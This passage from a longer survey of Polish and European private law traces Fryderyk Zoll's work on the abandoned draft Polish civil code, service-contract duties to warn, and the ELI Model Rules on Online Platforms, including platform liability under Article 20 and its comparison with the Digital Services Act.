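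The change matters most if the bakery wants its money back. Under the 1964 code, neither set of rules may help it do so, because the delay is over and the manufacturer is repairing the thermostat. With a single concept, a court could consider the late delivery, the fault and the idle week together and decide whether they amount to a breach serious enough to end the contract. Sellers would lose some certainty, because they now know fairly precisely when a buyer can end the contract over a late or defective delivery.

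The planned law of obligations would also have changed the rules on damages. According to the explanations to the revised general part, it no longer measured a debtor's duties and liability by due care, so the manufacturer could not have expected to avoid liability just by showing that it had been as careful as ovenmakers usually are.

The Commission provisionally adopted the draft after various changes, but Zoll considered it far from finished. The EU had first proposed a consumer rights directive that would have left member states very little room, and then a common sales law that a Polish code could not sensibly ignore. The Commission's *Sprawozdanie z działalności Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego w latach 2011–2015* records that the 2014 act on consumer rights, which the Commission had drafted, unified and clarified the seller's liability for defects. However, the act kept the separate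 regime for defects that the 2009 draft would have abolished.

### Duties to warn in service contracts

The next step was to rewrite the rules on particular contracts. In *Założenia projektu zobowiązań świadczenia usług w nowym kodeksie cywilnym* (2014), Pecyna and Zoll argued that the traditional law of obligations derives its general rules from sale, in which a finished thing changes owner once, whereas a service creates its value as it is performed. They said, without giving a source, that services made up more than 70% of all contracts, and they wanted to rebuild even the general rules of obligations around services.

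Zoll chaired the ten-member team that drafted the new rules on services, and Pecyna edited the resulting text, the Commission's *Projekt zespołu problemowego Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego do spraw regulacji świadczenia usług*. The team started from the DCFR, which separates services, mandate (acting on another's behalf) and franchising, but wanted to put them all in one group. Courts now apply the 1964 code's provisions on mandate to other services by analogy. The team planned to reverse this, so that the general rules on services would apply directly to mandate.

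The duties to warn run through the whole contract. Take a homeowner who wants a stone terrace laid in November:

- **Before the contract**, the builder must warn the owner if the work may fail to achieve its purpose, damage the owner's other interests, or take longer or cost more than the owner could reasonably expect. The DCFR lists the same risks. A builder who ought to know that frost will crack fresh mortar must therefore say so. The owner has a matching duty to mention, for example, an old cellar under the lawn that will slow the work down.
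- **When the owner gives instructions**, the builder must warn of any such risk that they create. If the owner insists on a cheaper stone despite a timely warning and the stone splits, the owner has no claim for it.
- **When an obstacle appears** that the builder could not have prevented, the builder must notify the owner promptly. The builder can then secure the site, wait for instructions and charge for securing it, but loses that payment if the notice comes late.

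The draft is stricter with advisers. They must warn the client of the risks of the decision the client may take, and must normally mention a different kind of service that would help, even if they do not offer it. If the advice justified the client's decision, the law presumes that the client relied on it.

These duties are narrower than the general duty to inform in the Acquis Principles, which had been heavily criticised. A builder must warn the owner only about certain risks that the builder knew of or should have foreseen and that the owner had no reason to know. Enforcement is the weak point, because the two articles on warnings before the contract specify no consequence for failing to warn. A client would have had to rely on the general rules, which were also unfinished.

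The text was also unfinished in other ways. It has two Articles 13 and two Articles 14, but no Article 5. It requires providers to work with due care, although the planned law of obligations was supposed to stop using that standard to measure a debtor's duties. Pecyna had also drafted rules on medical treatment, most of which the team never discussed. She and Zoll described the whole text as an incomplete version from 10 February 2015, the day the Commission's term ended.

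A different group drafted the rules on liability for damage outside contracts. It kept fault as the basis of liability, with many exceptions, but presumed fault once the victim had shown that the conduct was unlawful. If a cyclist rode through a garden fence, for example, the owner would have to show that this was unlawful, and the cyclist would then have to prove that they were not at fault, perhaps because a child had run into the road. Zoll thought the drafters could have been more innovative and had perhaps given too little attention to the model rules of international research groups, though he did not say which of those rules he would have preferred.

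### The end of the work in 2015

Zoll was not on the official list of the Commission's 12 members in October 2008, so he probably began work on the 2009 draft as an outside expert. The Commission's *Sprawozdanie z działalności Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego za 2011 rok* lists him as a member appointed in February 2011 for four years. He returned for the next term in March 2015.

That term lasted nine months. On 17 December 2015, a month after a new government had taken office, the chairman, his deputy and every member lost their posts. Uniwersytet SWPS, in *Profesor Marcin Asłanowicz w Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego*, attributes the dissolution to the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. The Commission's last report, *Sprawozdanie z działalności Komisji Kodyfikacyjnej Prawa Cywilnego w 2015 r.*, gives no reason but does show how far the code had come:

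| Part of the new code | State in December 2015 |
|---|---|
| Book I, general part | Commission had adopted a second version |
| Book II, general rules on obligations | Working-group draft, not yet adopted |
| Book II, particular contracts | Partial drafts |
| Book III, property | Working-group draft, not yet adopted |
| Book IV, family law | Working group appointed |
| Book V, inheritance | Partial drafts covering most of the book |

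After almost ten years, the Commission had approved one of the code's five books, and that book depended on the other four.

The drafters continued without the ministry. Former members of Machnikowski's team wrote the explanations to the general part, which the Commission had no longer been able to discuss. The Jagiellonian University posted the text on a website for the draft, which was now an academic one. Uniwersytet Warszawski's *Program konferencji w dniu 29 kwietnia 2016 r.* (2016) lists Zoll as a speaker on unfair terms at a Warsaw conference about the draft. There is no record that the group completed the remaining books.

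### A new Commission and the old code

Adam Bodnar, who became justice minister in December 2023, brought back the codification commissions. He appointed a separate one for family law, which is closer to Zoll's view than to the Green Book's. The government's *Notatki biograficzne*, an undated set of notes on the members of the new civil law Commission, includes Zoll, Machnikowski, Pisuliński and Roman Trzaskowski, four of the five people who revised the general part.

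Pisuliński said in Rzeczpospolita's *Państwo chce darmowej pracy ekspertów. Potrzebna ustawa o komisjach kodyfikacyjnych* (2025) that the working groups do most of the work, and that their outside experts are unpaid and no longer reimbursed for travel. A new civil code would need many such experts; in 2015 the Commission had a dozen groups working on it.

The 1964 code is still in force in 2026, and the official gazette, Dziennik Ustaw, published a new consolidated text, *Kodeks cywilny* (2026), in June. The Commission is drafting amendments to it. One draft, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy*, inserts 16 articles on limitation periods, the time after which a debtor can refuse to pay. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rewolucja w przedawnieniu długów. To będzie problem dla milionów Polaków* (2026), the basic period would fall from six years to three, while a creditor who has won in court would have ten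 years to collect. The abandoned general part also covered limitation, so some of its subject matter is returning as an amendment. Another draft, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), replaces the ten articles on dangerous products with 16 new ones, presumably to implement the EU's 2024 directive on the subject.

The Commission has a new codification of court procedure on its agenda. Rzeczpospolita's *Profesor UJ rezygnuje z pracy w zespole przy ministrze Żurku* (2026) mentions a working group for it, which a Kraków professor left in June to protest the arrest of a journalist. No public document shows a similar group for the civil code as a whole.

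In 2012 Zoll expected the new code to take at least another decade. This was far more realistic than the Green Book's estimate of two or three years, but he was counting on continuous research and an international debate. The drafters had three more years, and then there was no Commission for about eight. If the code needs as much preparation as he thought, most of that decade of work remains. He has also been right in his forecast that Poland could manage with the 1964 code for quite some time.

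## Online platforms, digital contracts and artificial intelligence

Zoll's 2012 article on the Polish code also briefly discusses the digital economy in its part on property law, which governs rights that belong to one person alone and that everyone else must respect. Zoll wrote that these rights had long been a foundation of every economic and legal order, but that the foundation was now crumbling because the digital world was growing fast and services were replacing sales. Someone who buys a record, for example, owns it and can lend or resell it, while a subscriber to a streaming service owns no recording and depends on the contract. Zoll found it very hard to predict where this would lead and was fairly sure only that property law would look different in the future.

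Zoll's later work with Pecyna on service contracts dealt mainly with a provider and a client. An online platform is a third party that often controls most of the transaction while maintaining that it is only an intermediary. Zoll worked on this problem for the rest of the decade.

### From a draft directive to model rules

In 2015 and 2016 the Research Group on the Law of Digital Services drafted an EU directive on online intermediary platforms. Zoll also published a 2016 article on the platform economy with three Osnabrück colleagues, Christoph Busch, Hans Schulte-Nölke and Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska. The European Law Institute (ELI) then took over the project. These four and Gerhard Dannemann of Berlin served as reporters, leading the discussions and writing up the results. The project team first met in Kraków in January 2017, and Zoll attended five of its six listed meetings. At the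 last one, in Brussels in June 2019, the drafters also discussed the text with leading platform operators. The project resulted in the *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019), which ELI's members adopted in March 2020.

The reporters describe the text as a joint effort and do not attribute any article to an individual. However, in 2018 Zoll published a sole-authored chapter in French on whether operators should be liable when suppliers fail to perform. The rule on that question is the one most clearly connected with him.

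The 2016 draft would have bound every member state to the same level of protection, while the final Model Rules are a voluntary model for legislators anywhere and for industry. The draft covered only platforms on which customers conclude contracts, but Article 1 of the final version also covers sites that carry suppliers' advertisements, compare offers or publish reviews. Ordinary search engines and social networks are excluded unless they also provide one of these services.

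The draft allowed an operator to leave it to customer reviews to correct a supplier's misleading statement, if it could prove that the reviews had done so. This option was later dropped. Article 9 now requires the operator, once notified, to take reasonable steps to have the statement corrected or removed. It must also try to warn customers who have already concluded a contract and may have believed the statement.

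Many of the articles extend a narrow rule of existing law, a method the Acquis Group also used. Article 11, for instance, requires operators to pass on messages between customers and suppliers without undue delay, a duty the reporters took from the package travel directive. Each article lists its sources, and the reporters often point out in the comments where they went beyond them. Readers had found this harder to see in the Acquis Principles.

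### Three contracts

Article 2 separates three contracts that a customer may see as one. Someone who books a room online has a platform-customer contract with the operator about using the site and a supplier-customer contract with the host about the stay. The host has a platform-supplier contract with the operator. The definition of a supplier-customer contract covers barter and payment with data as well as payment in money.

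Article 13 requires the operator to tell the customer prominently, at the earliest opportunity and again directly before the booking, that the contract will be with a supplier and not with the operator. Under Article 14, the operator must also make sure the customer knows whether the supplier is a trader, because consumer law normally protects customers only against traders. The operator may rely on what the supplier tells it unless its own data give it reason for doubt, for example if a host who claims to be a private individual has forty flats and hundreds of reviews.

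If the operator breaches Article 13, Article 19 lets the customer use every remedy against the operator that is available against the supplier. The reporters took this partly from the *Wathelet* judgment of 2016, in which the Court of Justice held that a buyer could treat a garage as the seller if it had sold a car for a private owner without making that clear to the buyer.

Hosts get some protection too, since an operator can cut off their income by closing their accounts. Article 17 requires an operator ending a contract to give 30 days' notice in the first year, 60 in the second and 90 after that, unless it has a compelling reason to end the contract at once. The reporters borrowed the rising scale from the directive on commercial agents. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses requires a flat 30 days' notice. Under Article 12, an operator that changes its terms must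 give a month's notice, explain the changes and act in good faith.

### Rankings and reviews

Most customers choose from the first few results, so the order matters a great deal. Article 4 requires the operator to disclose the main parameters behind a ranking and their relative importance. It must also disclose whether payments from a supplier, or financial or corporate ties with one, have influenced the result. The operator may keep its algorithm secret and withhold details that would make the ranking easy to manipulate. Customers may not learn much from a list of parameters without the formula, but a host can at least find out whether price or cancellations count for more.

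For reviews, the reporters used a technique from product safety law. Article 5 sets a general standard, professional diligence, and presumes that an operator meets it if its system follows a recognised technical standard, such as ISO 20488 on online reviews, or the criteria in Article 6. Those criteria are quite specific:

- The operator must take reasonable steps to check that a review rests on a genuine experience.
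- If it knows or should know that a host gave a guest a bottle of wine for writing a review, it must label the review. If the wine was for a *good* review, it must not publish it.
- It may remove a review only for a legitimate reason, which it must give to the author.
- Users must be able to read reviews in date order, and a system that drops old reviews must keep them for at least 12 months.

Article 7 is the most inventive of these rules. A host with 300 good reviews on one site starts with none on another, which discourages hosts from leaving. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to take their data elsewhere, but it covers only data they have provided themselves and does not protect companies. Under Article 7, the operator must offer a way to transfer existing reviews to another platform, at least monthly and when the contract ends. The second platform may refuse them,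 so the right would help most where a newcomer wants to attract established hosts.

### The holiday flat

Suppose a family uses an online platform to book a week in a two-bedroom flat on the Baltic coast for 700 euros. The platform tells them twice, in large type, that their contract is with the owner, who lets the flat privately when she is away. They arrive to find only one bedroom and complain to the owner that evening, but she does not reply. Assume the applicable law entitles them to 200 euros back.

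Article 19 does not help them, because the platform disclosed its role. Article 20 may. It gives customers the supplier's remedies against the operator if they "can reasonably rely on the platform operator having a predominant influence over the supplier". It lists seven criteria:

| Criterion in Article 20(2) | The family's booking |
|---|---|
| (a) Customers can conclude the contract only through the platform | Met |
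| (b) Operator withholds the supplier's identity or contact details until afterwards | Met: the owner's name came with the confirmation |
| (c) Operator uses only payment systems that let it hold back the money | Met: it pays the owner after arrival |
| (d) Operator essentially determines the terms | Met: one set of house rules and cancellation terms for all flats |
| (e) Operator sets the price | Met |
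| (f) Marketing focuses on the operator, not the suppliers | Partly: the photographs show the flat, the advertising shows the brand |
| (g) Operator promises to monitor suppliers beyond its legal duties | Not met |

A court would very probably find predominant influence here, and the family could then claim the 200 euros from the platform. Consumer law does not apply to their contract with the owner because she is a private person, but Article 21 applies it to their claim against the platform as if she were a business. Under the same article, their complaint to her also counts as notice to the platform. Article 26 prevents the platform operator from excluding any of this in its terms.

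The platform can recover the money from the owner under Article 25. But if consumer law gives the family more against the platform than they could have claimed from the owner, the article does not make clear who bears the difference. If the owner did, a private person would indirectly bear a trader's liability. It seems fairer to leave the extra cost with the platform, which chose to let private owners offer flats on its terms.

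Article 20 would almost certainly not apply if the family had used a listings site where the owner sets the rent and the family rings her to arrange the stay and the payment. The European Law Institute's project page, *ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms*, gives Airbnb as an example of a platform, but the Court of Justice noted in December 2019 that Airbnb did not set or cap its hosts' rents. The family's platform has more control than that. If the platform itself had advertised the second bedroom, it would be liable under Article 22 for the damage caused by its misleading statement, regardless of its influence over the owner.

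The platform operator has no general duty to monitor its users, but Article 8 makes it liable if it ignores credible evidence of crime or serious danger. For example, if an earlier guest had reported a hidden camera in a rented flat and the operator had done nothing, a parent who booked the flat for a family could claim damages. The children could too, even though they have no contract with anyone.

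### Should the platform have to pay?

Article 20 makes the operator liable for a contract that it did not conclude, even after it has told the customer that it is not a party. People usually answer for their own promises, and the 2016 draft came closer to that principle. Its Article 16 began by exempting operators that prominently presented themselves as intermediaries, then listed exceptions, including predominant influence. The final version has no such opening exemption.

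The reporters base the rule on the customer's reliance. In their view, an operator that sets prices and holds the money provides more than a neutral technical service, and customers trust the offer because of its involvement. They point to a provision of the German civil code that makes an intermediary liable if it has claimed particular trust during negotiations, but acknowledge that Article 20 goes further because it covers the supplier's actual performance. Busch (2026), in *The ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms*, adds that the rule does not interfere with general contract law. The family's contract is still with the owner, but the family can also claim against the operator.

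The case law supports the rule less than the list of sources suggests. *Wathelet* supports Article 19 much better than Article 20, because the buyer there might not have known about the private owner. The *Uber* judgments concerned whether states could regulate the company as a transport business. The reporters also cite a US appeals court's ruling that Amazon could be liable as the seller of other firms' goods. That case concerned an injury from a defective product, and the full court had set the ruling aside in August 2019 to rehear the case. None of these courts held that an openly disclosed intermediary must refund part of the price of someone else's disappointing service.

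A better argument for the rule is practical. The family has gone home, and suing in another country would cost more than the 200 euros at stake. The platform still does business with the owner and can deduct the sum from her next payment. It also decides which owners to admit, so it can exclude those who repeatedly advertise bedrooms that don't exist. Its right of redress is worth little if the owner is insolvent or has left the site, but someone has to bear the loss, and the platform can spread it over many bookings, though fees would presumably rise somewhat.

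Operators have a stronger complaint about uncertainty. The seven criteria have no fixed weights, and the final text changed "are to be considered" to "may be considered". The reporters did this deliberately, describing the list as indicative and leaving each case to a court or a neutral evaluator. A platform that meets five criteria can guess the outcome, but one that meets three would have to design its service without knowing whether it was responsible for thousands of suppliers.

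The last criterion also discourages a promise that customers would value, because an operator that promises to inspect flats becomes more likely to be liable than one that promises nothing. The 2016 draft included this criterion only as an option. The reporters kept it but limited it to monitoring "beyond what is required by law", so an operator does not increase its risk of liability merely by obeying its legal duties.

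### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries, on 15 December 2020. Two days later, Zoll and the other reporters gave a first assessment of the proposal in a debate with guests from the online retailer Zalando and the European Consumer Organisation, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms Discussed* (2020). The notice gives no details of their arguments.

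For a while, the liability rule had a real chance of becoming law. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for the Act to cover marketplaces with "predominant influence over suppliers", though only where no manufacturer, importer or distributor in the EU could be held liable. In slides from June 2021, Busch compared Article 20 of the Model Rules with an amendment to the Commission's proposal. The amendment listed six criteria for a platform's control over traders, and the first five repeated the Model Rules almost word for word. This overlap can hardly be a coincidence and is the clearest evidence that legislators used the text.

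The articles of the final Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, do not include the list. The Act normally protects platforms from liability for illegal content that users post without the platform's knowledge. Article 6(3) withdraws that protection in consumer law if an average consumer would believe that the platform, or someone under its authority or control, is providing the product or service. This resembles the reliance test in Article 20, but it only removes a defence, so the family with the missing bedroom would still need another law that gave them a claim against the platform.

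In other respects the Act is stricter. Marketplaces must collect traders' details and make best efforts to check them before letting the traders sell, whereas the Model Rules let operators trust what suppliers tell them until there is reason for doubt. Public authorities can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, while the Model Rules rely mostly on lawsuits by users. But the Act exempts small firms from its special duties for marketplaces and has no equivalent of the rule on moving reviews.

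Busch also matches the rule on rankings with Article 27 of the Act, and the duty to give suppliers space for their legal information with Article 31. The similarity on rankings is weak evidence of influence, because the reporters had drawn on the 2019 regulation, which the Commission knew at least as well.

Busch presented the Model Rules again on 13 February 2026 in New York, at the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafted the UN sales convention. In his slides, he pointed to parallels in EU legislation but named no country that has enacted the rules. The rules have also been translated into Japanese.

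### Digital content and AI

Zoll's other digital work belongs mostly to the law of sale. The 2019 directive on the sale of goods also covers goods with digital elements, such as a watch that needs software to function, and requires sellers to ensure that consumers receive updates. In 2021 he wrote an article with Wiewiórowska-Domagalska, Wojciech Bańczyk and Katarzyna Południak-Gierz on how Poland should bring this directive into its law. Południak-Gierz (2023) refers to it in *Dochodzenie roszczeń konsumenckich względem dostawców treści i usług cyfrowych*, a study of consumers' claims against digital suppliers. Zoll and Reiner Schulze's textbook *European Contract Law* also covers the two 2019 directives, and Południak-Gierz (2022) cites it on their background in *Wpływ regulacji dyrektywy 2019/770 oraz dyrektywy 2019/771 z zakresu rękojmi*.

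In January 2023, Poland put the new rules on both goods and digital content into its consumer rights act. The rules on sellers' liability to consumers had been in a separate act from 2002 and in the civil code from 2014 until then. These moves support Zoll's complaint in 2012 that chance decided where European rules ended up.

Very little by Zoll on AI has been found, and no text on liability for AI, automated contracting or data, although a complete list of his publications might contain one. The programme of *Nowe technologie i sztuczna inteligencja*, an online conference of the Uniwersytet Pedagogiczny w Krakowie, lists him as a speaker on 16 October 2020, in a panel on private law and AI. His 15-minute talk was about the Model Rules, and its title described them as "towards a new model of liability". Other speakers on the panel addressed AI and civil liability. Article 3 of the Model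 Rules touches on automation by requiring contract terms in a machine-readable format so that software can analyse them.

The law has since changed. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI, as AutomatykaOnline's *Odpowiedzialność za działania sztucznej inteligencji w Europie* reports. The proposal dealt mainly with fault-based claims, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.
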